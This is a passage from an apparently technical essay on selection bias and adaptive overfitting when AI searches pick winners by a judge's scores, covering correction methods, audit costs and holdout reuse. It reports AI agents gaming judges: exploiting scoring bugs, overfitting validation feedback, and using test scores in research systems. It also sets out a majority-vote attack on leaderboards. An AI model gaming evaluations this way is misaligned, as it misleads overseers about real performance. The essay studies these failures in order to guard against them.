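The simplest remedy is to test the winner on 500 new questions and report only the new result, with the ordinary margin of 3.9 points. This takes one extra test, however many models competed. Averaging the old and new results would bring back half the bias. A new set of questions works only once, because if the agent resumes its search whenever the new result is disappointing, those questions become part of the search.

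If no new questions are available, the user can pick the winner using half of each model's questions and report its accuracy on the other half. The margin grows to 5.5 points, and the choice gets worse because it uses noisier scores. Neufeld and colleagues describe a similar method, data thinning, for when each candidate has only one score. Adding suitable random noise splits a normally distributed score into two independent parts, one for choosing and one for reporting. This requires knowing how noisy the original score is.

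*Simultaneous intervals* are wide enough to cover all the candidates at once. The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the ten, so a margin that allows for the largest error also covers the winner. With a Bonferroni correction, the margin for ten models is 2.8 standard errors, which gives an interval of 70.4% to 81.6%. The margin grows to 4.1 standard errors for 1,000 models and 5.5 for a million.

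Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, applied this idea to regression, where researchers often choose which variables to include after seeing the data. With ten possible variables, there are 5,120 coefficients a researcher might report. The paper's intervals are valid for all of these coefficients, even if the researcher chose variables by eye or changed course halfway, as long as the list of possible variables was fixed in advance. The intervals widen as the number of possible variables p grows, at a rate between √(ln p) and √p, depending on how the variables are related.

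A simultaneous interval contains the true value often enough overall, but it can miss too often when the search picks a worse candidate, leaving the user overconfident in those cases. In another simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, one candidate was four standard errors better than the rest. Bonferroni intervals with a 90% target contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when a worse candidate won. Ordinary intervals never contained it in those cases.

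*Conditional inference* is designed to give 95% coverage whichever candidate wins. In the example, the runner-up scored 75%, so the best model had to score above 75% to win. The interval, 61.0% to 79.6%, therefore contains the true accuracies for which a score of 76% would be unsurprising among scores above 75%. It includes 65% because a model that weak, if it beat 75% at all, would most likely do so by only a little. If the runner-up had scored 70%, the interval would be 71.9% to 79.9%, almost the same as the ordinary interval.

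Such intervals are so wide after close contests that their average width is infinite. Close contests are normal when the candidates are repeated samples from one generator. Neufeld and colleagues still prefer the conditional guarantee but concede that it can be too strict to be useful.

One compromise is to correct mainly for the candidates that had a real chance of winning, as Zrnic and Fithian (2024) do in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*. If three of the ten models were in contention and the others were far behind, the margin would be close to a correction for three, or 2.4 standard errors. Another compromise is to add some randomness to the choice, which leaves more information for the interval. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*. They report choices almost as good as picking the top scores, with shorter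 intervals than existing methods. They suggest using the method for the top models on leaderboards.

A user who reports several candidates can aim for a looser target, the *false coverage rate*. This is the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value, counted as zero when nothing is reported. In *False Discovery Rate-Adjusted Multiple Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005) control this rate by setting the confidence level of each interval to 1 − Rα/N when R of N candidates are reported. For the top three of ten models at α = 5%, each interval has a confidence level of 98.5% and a margin of 4.9 points. In an example from *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008), the method selected 932 of 100,000 estimates, and 4.6% of their intervals missed.

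For a single winner, this is the same as Bonferroni. For longer lists, it has two weaknesses. First, reporting more candidates makes every interval narrower. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) points out that this gives an analyst a reason to pad the list. Second, *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) reports that the intervals that miss the true value are concentrated among the highest-ranked candidates. Those are the candidates a user is most likely to pick.

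### Shrinkage

Bayesian shrinkage moves the winning score toward the average. The ten scores have a variance of 8, of which about 4 comes from test noise and the other 4 from real differences between the models. If the noise and the real differences are both normally distributed, the best estimate of the winner's true score keeps half of its lead over the average, which gives 73.5%.

| Method | 95% interval for the best model |
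|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1% to 79.9% |
| Simultaneous (Bonferroni) | 70.4% to 81.6% |
| Conditional on winning | 61.0% to 79.6% |
| Shrinkage | 70.7% to 76.3% |

The shrinkage interval is the narrowest because it uses an extra assumption, the *prior*, which describes how true accuracy varies between candidates. If the prior is right, the interval needs no correction for the number of candidates, because it already accounts for the score used to choose the winner.

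Ten scores are too few to estimate the prior well. By the usual formula, they are compatible with keeping anywhere from none to 85% of the top model's lead over the average, which puts its estimated accuracy between 71% and 75%. A wrong prior also causes larger errors as the search grows. If the prior assumes that the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points but the actual figure is 1, the shrunken estimate is too high by an average of 1.0 point for the best of ten models and 2.6 points for the best of 10,000.

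With 10,000 scores the user could estimate that standard deviation accurately. But the winner comes from the extreme top of the distribution, and the user can learn little about that region from the other scores. Suppose one model in 1,000 has seen the test answers, which adds 10 points to its score. A search over 10,000 models will include about ten of these, and one of them will usually win, with a score near 85%. Shrinkage lowers the estimate to 78%, but the model's true accuracy is about 73%.

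A prior that allowed for leaked answers would fix this case, but someone would have to think of leaks beforehand. If each candidate gets its own prior, such as another model's prediction of its quality, the search will favor candidates whose priors overstate their quality. Shrinking every score by the same fraction doesn't change which candidate wins.

The other intervals also do not account for systematic error. A fresh sample helps with leaked answers only if the new questions have not leaked too.

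### From one winner to a whole system

Someone who picks one model and keeps it needs to know how reliable that model is. A company that runs a new search for every task may care more about how often its searches choose well. *Valuing Winners* (2026) draws a similar distinction between the error for one selected option and the average error over repeated selections. It treats the shortfall from the best available option as a third quantity.

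For a best-of-N system, the *reliability* at breadth n is the chance that the highest-scoring of n candidates is good. In *The geometry of AI validation*, Fitas (2026) studies how much an auditor can learn about this reliability and what resources that requires.

Give every candidate a percentile u between 0 and 1, according to where its score falls among all the candidates the generator could produce for the task. Let g(u) be the chance that a candidate at percentile u is good. The best of n candidates falls below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n. The winner's percentile therefore has density n × u^(n−1), and

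reliability at breadth n = ∫ n × u^(n−1) × g(u) du, from u = 0 to 1

When a search considers only one candidate, every percentile of the judge's scores is equally likely to supply the winner. With 8 candidates, the top 1% supply only 8% of winners. With 100, the top 1% supply 63% and the top 5% supply over 99%. Small searches rarely select the candidates that usually win large ones, so, as Dorner and colleagues proved, their results need not predict those of large searches.

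For example, suppose the reliability is 50% at both breadth 1 and breadth 2. The middle half of the candidates might be good and the top and bottom quarters bad, in which case best-of-100 would almost always be wrong. But both reliabilities would be the same if the top and bottom quarters were good and the middle half bad, and best-of-100 would then almost always be right.

Knowing the reliability at more breadths rules out such broad bands, but finer ones can still fit. Fitas derives the largest possible gap exactly. If the reliability is 50% at every breadth from 1 to 8, it could be anything from 4.7% to 95.3% at breadth 100. If it is 50% at every breadth up to 20, the range narrows to between 47% and 53%. The number of breadths needed grows with the square root of the breadth being predicted, so a range this narrow at breadth 10,000 would require about 210.

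Fitas also tried this on real data, using 100 programs for each of 164 coding exercises. The judge was a set of unit tests written by a language model. For programs written by an 8-billion-parameter model, the averages at breadths 1 to 8 were compatible with a best-of-100 reliability from 0.186 to 0.992. The observed value was 0.715. Adding breadths 9 to 20 narrowed the range to 0.690–0.737, but only by treating the averages as exact. Allowing for the limited number of exercises widened it to 0.102–0.999.

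The extreme values require odd patterns, and Fitas does not suggest that they are typical. The uncertainty would be much smaller if higher-scoring candidates were never less likely to be good than lower-scoring ones, and if g changed only gradually. But an auditor who assumed this would ignore the failures that matter most, in which the highest-scoring candidates are bad.

Reliability can also fall on some tasks even when the average rises. On the same exercises, going from one program to 100 raised average reliability from 53.6% to 71.5%, but reliability fell by more than one percentage point on ten of the exercises, and by 72 points on one of those ten.

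### What an audit costs

Testing more small searches only measures the same averages more precisely. An auditor learns more by recording each candidate's percentile and checking some of the candidates to see whether they are good. This requires generating and scoring candidates, and labeling some of them by the true standard, which might take hours of expert review. Fitas counts these two kinds of work separately.

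Suppose the auditor inspects C candidates and labels T of them. For the best possible audit, the mean squared error at the worst breadth up to N, under the least favorable g, is proportional to

(1 + ln N)/T + N/C

up to constant factors, and never more than a constant. For a fixed accuracy, the labels needed grow with the logarithm of N, and the candidates grow in proportion to N.

The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of breadth because breadths 1, 16, 256 and so on depend on mostly separate ranges of percentiles. Reliability could differ unexpectedly in any range, so each needs its own labels. The number of candidates needed grows faster because the top 1/N of candidates supply about 63% of the winners at breadth N, and an auditor finds only one such candidate in every N. Neither unlimited labels nor a better choice of which candidates to label would reduce the number of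 candidates needed.

Labeling candidates at random wastes most of the labels on low scores. Fitas's design samples each percentile u in proportion to the largest weight, n × u^(n−1), that it has at any breadth n up to N. For N = 100, about 24% of the labels go to the top 1% of candidates and 19% to the bottom half. The auditor then estimates reliability at a given breadth by reweighting the labels to match that breadth's winners. No label's weight in the estimate exceeds 2.7, so a few lucky or unlucky labels can't dominate it, and the auditor can use the same labels for all 100 breadths.

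The next table applies Fitas's error formulas to a target of 5 percentage points for the root-mean-square error at any breadth up to N.

| N | Labels, random choice | Labels, Fitas's design | Candidates, Fitas's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 270 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 440 | 1,000,000 |

The design inspects twice as many candidates as random labeling, which needs only one candidate per label, but it requires far fewer labels. This is useful when labels require an expert and candidates are easy to produce, but much less so when each candidate is a trained model.

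Fitas tested the design on 82 held-out coding exercises, simulating 2,000 audits with 500 labels each and recording the largest error across breadths 1 to 100. For a smaller model's programs, the 95th percentile of that error fell from 0.143 with random labeling to 0.060 with the new design. For a larger model's programs, it fell from 0.079 to 0.048. Much of the gain came from labeling high-scoring programs, since a cruder design that mostly labeled the top 5% reached 0.077 for the smaller model. The guaranteed margins were much wider than the actual errors. A band meant to contain the whole curve with 95% confidence was still up to 24 points wide.

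The design requires knowing each candidate's percentile, so the auditor must first score a large pool. Fitas's alternative avoids this step by having the auditor run complete searches and label a candidate only when it beats every earlier score. This happens about five times on average in a search over 100 candidates, and the labeled candidates are the ones that would have won at each breadth up to 100. The alternative was less accurate in the simulations.

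All of this assumes that candidates for a task are independent, the generator and judge stay the same, and the labels are correct. The coding results also come from existing collections of programs, so they don't show what an audit of a new system would save.

### Certifying a curve on a fixed benchmark

Developers often plot accuracy against breadth and choose the breadth where the curve looks best or levels off. This is also a way of selecting a winner, and separate error margins for each point don't account for that selection, but a band that covers the whole curve does. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) aim to reduce the resources needed to produce such bands.

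Fitas's bands can cover tasks drawn from a larger population. Sarkar and Baichoo mainly consider a fixed list of questions, such as a benchmark, and draw conclusions only about those questions. At breadth 64, about three-quarters of the variance in whether the chosen answer is correct comes from some questions being harder than others. That part of the variance does not add to the sampling error of an audit that visits every question equally often.

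To certify every breadth up to N within a margin ε on a list of L questions, the number of answers needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

N/ε + min(L, 1/ε²) + S/ε²

The first term accounts for ruling out rare answers that would win large searches, and the second accounts for telling the questions apart. In the third term, S is the sum of the remaining variance within questions along the curve. If each search used a new question from a population, the total would instead be proportional to N/ε², which is about 65,500 with N = 64 and ε = 1/32. On a tested benchmark of 100 questions, the three terms for a fixed list add up to about 4,800. Actual totals are several times higher because both figures leave out constants and logarithms.

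The practical method runs two searches on each question in every pair of rounds. The fraction of questions where one chosen candidate is correct and the other is wrong directly measures the variance within questions, however hard the questions are. Once the audit has a result for searches over large numbers of candidates, it stops generating searches that long.

They tested the new method on 100 science and engineering questions answered by GPT-6-luna, using the model's own confidence in its wording as the score. Certifying the curve up to breadth 64 within about 3 points took 79,133 answers, close to the 78,656 predicted by a formula fitted to earlier data. A standard fixed-size design needed 192,000, and Fitas's version without percentiles needed 257,216, though the comparison is a little unfair to Fitas's method because it doesn't exploit the fixed list. The new method loses its advantage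 when the user needs less precision. With a margin of about 6 points, it needed more answers than the best competing method on all 185 stored datasets reserved for testing.

The certified reliability of the chosen answer rose only from 73.6% with one answer to 76.7% with 64, although 96% of searches over 64 answers contained a correct one. The audit cost $1.91, and knowing its result might save a developer from paying for 64 answers per question.

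The narrow margin applies only to those 100 questions. If they were a random sample and the user wanted to know about similar questions, Sarkar and Baichoo's formula would add about 20 points to the margin. With about 10,000 questions, it would add 2 points.

Both papers' cost laws require independent answers, so they don't cover an agent that revises its work after each verdict. Sarkar and Baichoo also give a band for that case. It treats each complete search as one observation, so candidates within a search can depend on one another as long as the searches are independent runs of the same system. Each observation therefore requires a full search, and the result doesn't apply if the system carries lessons from one search to the next.

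## How much worse is a search that learns from the judge's verdicts?

The standard corrections can fail badly in an adaptive search, because later candidates depend on the judge's earlier errors. In the worst case, a score's overstatement grows with the square root of the number of verdicts, rather than the square root of that number's logarithm. Studies of heavily reused benchmarks have found much less overstatement than this worst case, but in at least one experiment with an AI agent, none of the apparent gain was real.

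### Fixed and adaptive candidates

Suppose a judge scores k candidates on the same n examples, such as questions with known answers. A candidate's score is the share of those examples it gets right, and its true accuracy is the share it would get right among all examples of that kind. If the candidates are fixed before the examples are drawn, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a given candidate's score differs from its true accuracy by more than ε to 2e^(−2ε²n). Summing this bound over the k candidates shows that the chance of at least one such error is at most 2k × e^(−2ε²n).

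Setting that chance to 5% gives a margin of √(ln(40k)/(2n)). With 10,000 examples, the margin is 2.3 percentage points for 1,000 candidates and 3.0 points for a million. So for fixed candidates the error grows as √(log k/n). *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proves that no method of estimating the best candidate's accuracy can beat this rate in general.

The argument fails once scores influence later candidates. Hoeffding's inequality assumes a fixed candidate and random examples. A candidate designed after 500 scores depends on which examples the judge drew, so it may do well only on those examples. Bonferroni's and Holm's methods work under any dependence between candidates, but each p-value must be valid on its own. A bad candidate built from the judge's earlier errors gets a p-value below 5% more than 5% of the time.

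A correction can still work if it counts every candidate the agent might have produced. If the agent sees only pass or fail and its random choices are fixed in advance, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of k verdicts, each leading to one final candidate. Replacing k with 2^k in the formula turns the logarithm of k into a multiple of k, so the margin grows as √(k/n). For 1,000 verdicts on 10,000 examples, the margin is 19 points instead of 2.3.

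### A majority vote over random guesses

Blum and Hardt give a simple construction that produces inflation of this order. Coin flips decide 10,000 labels, so every candidate's true accuracy is 50%. An agent submits 1,000 random guesses at the whole list and sees each score. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the best of them averages about 51.6%.

The agent can get a much higher score by combining the guesses. It first flips every guess that scored below half, swapping all its answers. Scores differ from 50% by 0.4 points on average, so after the flips each list is right about 50.4% of the time. For each label, the agent then takes a majority vote over the 1,000 lists. On average 504 of the votes are right, with a standard deviation of 16, and the majority is right for about 60% of the labels. (Blum and Hardt drop the lists that scored below half instead of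 flipping them, which gives about 57%.)

| Guesses scored, k | Score of the best guess | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 51.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 79% | 50% |

With 1,000 guesses, the vote's score is 20 standard errors too high, so the vote would still pass after a Bonferroni correction for 1,001 candidates. The agent can write all 1,000 guesses before seeing any scores, because only the final candidate has to depend on them.

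Hiding the exact scores would not stop this attack, because the agent only needs to know whether each guess scored above or below half. Exact scores make the attack faster, because an agent that changes one answer at a time can see whether its score rises or falls by 0.01 points, and it knows every label after 10,001 submissions.

Blum and Hardt simulated their version on a leaderboard modeled on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. The leaderboard scored submissions against 4,000 of 12,000 random labels. The final submission scored far better than chance on those 4,000 and about 50% on the other 8,000, because the leaderboard scores contained no information about them.

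### Can any scoring method prevent it?

A judge does not have to report raw scores. In *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, Hardt and Ullman (2014) asked how many questions any method of answering could handle before it became inaccurate. The method has n examples from a population. An analyst repeatedly asks what share of the population has some property, choosing each question after seeing the earlier answers. An answer is accurate if it is close to the true share.

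If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, sample averages stay accurate for a number of questions almost exponential in n. For adaptive questions, Hardt and Ullman proved that no efficient method, meaning one that runs in polynomial time, can stay accurate much beyond n³ questions. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about n², which is roughly what the best efficient methods achieve. Both proofs assume, as much of cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

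The proof constructs an analyst who works out which examples the method holds. The analyst uses a fingerprinting code, which was designed to trace pirated films through hidden marks in each customer's copy. In Hardt and Ullman's version, the analyst asks about n² questions whose accurate answers reveal one of the examples, then excludes that example and starts again. After about n rounds, only a few examples remain unknown, and the analyst can easily find a question that the method gets wrong. Encryption prevents the method from extracting useful information from the questions.

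This analyst already knows what the population looks like, which a real one would not, and the data must have enough features. The theorem rules out a method that is efficient and safe against every possible analyst, but it does not show that an ordinary coding agent would happen to ask such questions. The limit is also high. With 10,000 examples, n² is 100 million questions, ignoring constants. Raw scores can fail after about n questions, as the majority vote shows, so better ways of answering, which the next section covers, could allow many more.

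With unlimited computing time, a method could answer exponentially many adaptive questions unless the number of features is very large. Steinke and Ullman show that with about n² features, no method can answer more than about n² questions, even with unlimited computing time.

### Learning the judge's systematic errors

All these bounds concern sampling noise, but feedback can also lead an agent to the judge's systematic errors.

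Suppose a bug in the scoring program gives top marks to any patch that contains two odd changes. Each change appears independently in one patch in 1,000, so both appear together in one patch in a million. A search over 2,000 independent patches finds such a patch 0.2% of the time. Now suppose that either change alone raises the score a little, and the agent keeps every change that raises the score. Each change has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in 2,000 patches, so the agent ends up with both about 75% of the time.

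Feedback can in this way break the Nε limit on the chance of submitting a dangerous candidate. The limit requires ε to hold for each new candidate, whatever happened before. Here ε starts at one in a million and rises to one in 1,000 once the agent has found one of the changes.

Feedback can also multiply the number of false approvals without changing the chance of at least one. If one patch in 1,000 contains a particular change that fools the judge, a search over 2,000 independent patches produces two false approvals on average. An agent that copies the change into every later patch once it has worked produces more than 1,100 on average. Both searches have an 86% chance of producing at least one. Retraining a model until it passes an alignment test creates a similar risk, which a later section covers.

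### Evidence from AI agents

Testing an AI agent on a full set of computer tasks is expensive, so Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, looked for small sets of tasks that predict the full score. In one experiment, a coding agent searched for better ways to do this, using six models' results on 107 tasks. Each method had to pick 32 tasks and predict a model's full score from them. The evaluation fitted the method to five models and measured its error on the sixth, leaving out each model in turn. The agent saw this validation error and could revise its method. The researchers kept a seventh model's results out of the search.

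Over 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model went from 3.90 to 4.00. The agent had made no progress, but someone who looked only at the validation error would have concluded that it had solved the problem.

With 34 attempts and only six models, k/n is above 5, so the theory gives no guarantee. But the feedback may not be the whole explanation. The agent also had the six models' results, so it may have fitted its methods to them directly instead of learning from 34 error figures. A single held-out model also gives only a rough estimate of the true error.

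In another experiment, agents found some real improvements. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, ran three searches for a better way to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The searches tried 661 methods in total, scoring each on 65 past forecasts. The best method from each search had errors 14%, 49% and 19% lower than those of a simple average of the forecasts. Shin then scored each of these three methods once on data from 2017 to 2025, which he assembled only after the searches ended. Two still beat the simple average, by 5.5% and 19%, while the third was 9% worse.

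Neither of the two surviving gains was statistically significant on the 36 new quarters. The new period also included the pandemic, so the economy itself may explain some of the decline. Two methods from an earlier study, which had beaten the simple average by 5% and 8% on the old data, beat it by only 3% on the new data.

Agents that compete in Kaggle contests run longer searches. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark built from 75 such contests, awards medals according to the final leaderboard because human submissions sometimes overfit the public one. In *AIRA2* (2026), Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues report that an earlier agent would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if it had chosen its final submission by test score instead of validation score. That gap overstates the harm from overfitting, since choosing by test score also favors submissions that were lucky on the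 test set.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested a possible remedy on 30 contests. In the usual setup, where agents split the data and measured their own scores, their average percentile rank on the contest leaderboards was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours, so two more days of search did not improve their rank. In the new setup, the system fixed the splits, hid the labels and scored every candidate in a separate container. It used one set of labels to guide the search and another to pick the final submission. The agents' average rank rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72 hours.

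Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the agents did little overfitting, although this result looks like strong evidence for it. If the agents had overfitted the labels that guided the search, picking the winner with those labels should have done clearly worse than picking it with unused ones, but the difference was marginal. They blame lucky data splits and faulty scoring code, including a bug that produced perfect validation scores. On that reading, most of the damage came from ordinary selection on noisy or broken scores, and little from agents learning the quirks of a fixed dataset. They add that overfitting may still appear as agents get more compute. The new setup changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them mattered most.

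A holdout protects against all this only if the system doesn't use it to choose. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out whole research projects, use test results to choose. For each system, they took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects, with the five ranked in the same order by training, validation and test results. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score, and changed nothing else.

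| Candidate the system chose | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

If the systems had ignored the test scores, the reversal would have made no difference. A system that acts on test scores can't report them as an independent check, even if it is reasonable to distrust a candidate that does well on validation and badly on the test.

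The experiment shows that the test scores influence the choice, but doesn't measure how much they inflate the reported results. The inflation from a single choice would be small here, because with 10,000 test examples, the best of five equally good candidates would look at most about 0.6 points better than it is. The risk is greater when the choice feeds back into the search, as in Agent Laboratory, which builds further improvements on the winning experiment.

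Readers of the resulting papers would have trouble noticing this kind of selection. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for it in 200 projects, half of which contained it. The model was right 53.5% of the time when given only the paper, barely better than guessing, and 70% of the time when also given the logs and code.

### Heavily reused benchmarks

Machine learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, which should be close to ideal conditions for overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) looked for it in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that had been heavily used for almost a decade. They built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and tested models from across that period on them.

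Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues split such a drop into overfitting to the old test set, a difference between the old and new kinds of image, and sampling noise. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images, so noise could account for only about one point of the drop.

To separate the other two parts, they compared older and newer models. The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new test set. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test set, the newest should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of the models barely changed. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and 1.1 points for ImageNet.

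The more likely explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest images from their pool, the models' ImageNet accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. Their comparison can't rule out a small amount of overfitting that affects every model equally. But it shows that years of choosing models by their test scores produced models that really were better.

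Kaggle contests allow a cleaner comparison, because the public and final leaderboards use different parts of the same test data. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two leaderboards in over a hundred contests and were surprised to find little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had seen the same in a contest to predict the quality of photos, with 1,785 scored submissions from 200 teams. The top 50 submissions scored slightly worse on the public leaderboard than on the final one, but chance could explain the difference.

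Deliberately tuning to the leaderboard can still produce a misleading score. In a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, described in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public leaderboard but finished eighth out of almost 2,000 participants, a small drop. Its score had a sharp peak on the public data that was missing from the final data.

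### When the reassuring results should fail

Blum and Hardt suggest that people often use a leaderboard only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best. The answer is usually no, which reveals very little. If at most 10 of 1,000 submissions count as improvements, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of verdicts, compared with 10³⁰¹ if any submission can pass or fail. By the counting argument above, the margin for 10,000 examples falls from 19 points to about 5.

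This protection disappears if the agent keeps every score and looks for patterns in them, as in the majority vote. AI agents are well suited to doing this. In Shin's setup, each new proposal drew on a log of every earlier attempt, including failures, and its score.

Another reason is that competing models tend to be alike. Blum and Hardt found that the top entries in the photo contest failed on roughly the same examples, so a lucky draw of examples helped them all and hardly affected their ranking. Suppose two models are each right on 75% of 10,000 questions. If their mistakes are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.6 points. If exactly one of them is right on 5% of the questions, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest, the standard error is 0.2 points. A generator loses this advantage if it produces very different candidates or varies its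 answers to see how the score responds.

Overfitting also matters less when there are large real improvements to find. During the years that Recht and colleagues studied, image models improved by tens of percentage points, far more than the noise in a test of 10,000 images. When the labels are coin flips, no real improvement is possible, so any gain is false. In most long searches, the easy improvements probably run out while the agent keeps picking whatever scores highest, so a growing share of the gains is false.

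The number of attempts per example (k/n) may matter most. The photo contest's public leaderboard used 3,600 examples, and the average team made about nine submissions. Kaggle limits how often teams can submit. Each of Shin's agents made over 200 attempts on 65 forecasts, and the agent in *CUA-SPEEDRUN* made 34 attempts on six models. These searches differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of k/n, but the worst overfitting occurred where k/n was highest. An agent can run thousands of experiments, whereas adding evaluation examples often takes expert work, so k/n is likely to rise.

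## How can a holdout be reused without losing its guarantee?

The simplest safe holdout is a sealed one, which the user sets aside before the search begins and uses only once, to score the final candidate. That candidate can't depend on examples the search never touched, so the ordinary margin of error applies however long or adaptive the search was. With 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of 1.4 percentage points. Kaggle's final leaderboard works this way, because teams see its scores only after the contest ends.

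A sealed holdout works only once, so every further check needs new data. Suppose a user wants to check 50 versions of a system during a search, with at most a 5% chance that any of the 50 scores is off by more than 2 points. Each check takes about 9,500 new examples, so all 50 take about 475,000. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes collecting fresh data for every such check as the only safe approach previously known, and shows how to use the same examples many times.

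### Counting the possible messages

Reusing a holdout is safe if the agent gets little information about it. All the feedback an agent receives during a search can be treated as one of M possible messages, where M is 2 for a single pass-or-fail result and 1,024 for a sequence of ten. If the agent's training data and random choices are fixed in advance, each message leads to one final candidate. We could therefore produce all M candidates without the holdout by running the agent once with each message.

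None of these candidates depends on the holdout, so the previous section's bound for k fixed candidates applies, with M in place of k. With n holdout examples, the chance that any of the M scores is off by more than ε is at most 2M × e^(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n))

The agent's actual candidate is one of the M, so its score is accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The earlier count of 2^k sequences of pass/fail verdicts is a special case.

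The margin depends on the logarithm of M, which is proportional to the length of the message in bits. With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the margin is 2.3 points with 10 bits of feedback and 6.0 points with 100 bits. M has to count every message the agent could have received, even if most of the actual answers are "no", because a "no" also carries information.

The same argument covers other kinds of error. If a test wrongly approves each candidate fixed in advance with probability at most β, it wrongly approves the agent's actual candidate with probability at most Mβ. This is in effect a Bonferroni correction over messages instead of candidates.

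Dwork and colleagues also use *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to the answers so that replacing any single holdout example changes the probability of any given answer by at most a small factor. An agent then can't fit its candidates closely to particular examples, even if the answers are long. Each approach covers cases the other doesn't, and Dwork and colleagues prove that a search can combine them and still have a guarantee.

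### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, the best-known algorithm from that paper, relies on differential privacy. The agent can use the training data freely but can reach the holdout only through the algorithm, which handles each candidate as follows:

1. Compute the candidate's average score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, return the training score.
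3. Otherwise, return the holdout score with noise added, and subtract one from a budget.
4. Once the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a candidate scores 74% on the training data and 73% on the holdout, the agent sees 74% and learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If the candidate scores 90% on the training data and 73% on the holdout, the agent sees a figure near 73%, which uses up some of the budget.

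Only candidates that overfit the training data use up the budget. The number of candidates the algorithm can handle therefore grows exponentially with the number of holdout examples, n, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than n². This is consistent with the proofs that no efficient method can answer much more than n² adaptive questions, because those proofs concern questions that all need an answer from the holdout.

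The guarantee is too weak to use directly. With the theorem's constants, keeping errors below 5 points for 1,000 candidates takes about 7 million holdout examples, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant to be applied directly, and they used less noise in their own experiment.

In that experiment, a program built a classifier to predict coin-flip labels from 10,000 random attributes, using 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. It kept the attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction on both sets, then combined 500 of them by vote. The classifier scored over 63% on the ordinary holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. When the program used Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy was within the 4-point threshold of the true accuracy. In a second version, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real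 signal, and the program still found a good classifier.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards, where the organizer sees only a list of answers and has no training score for comparison. The Ladder reports a new score only if that score beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a step of 1 point and a best score of 80%, the Ladder reports 80% for a submission that scores 80.6% and 82% for one that scores 81.7%.

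A step of size η allows only about 1/η improvements between the lowest possible score and the highest. A list of when each improvement happened and what the new score was describes the whole history of feedback. For k submissions, this list takes roughly (1/η) × log₂(k/η) bits, far fewer than k when k is large. A smaller step reports scores more precisely but allows more possible histories. The step size that best balances the two gives an error that grows as (log(k)/n)^(1/3), whereas the error for raw scores can grow as √(k/n).

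With 10,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's margin is about 16 points for 1,000 submissions and 19 points for a million. The margin grows slowly, but it is too wide for most purposes. It also applies only to the best score so far. The Ladder avoids the limit on adaptive questions by giving no estimate for a submission that fails to improve on the best.

Blum and Hardt also describe a version that doesn't require choosing a step. It reports a new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They call this test mainly heuristic, because it ignores both the number of submissions and their dependence on earlier scores. It still did well in practice. When they attacked it with a majority vote over random guesses, as in the previous section, the final score was inflated by no more than one would expect from picking the best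 of that many guesses. On the real submissions to the photo contest, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method.

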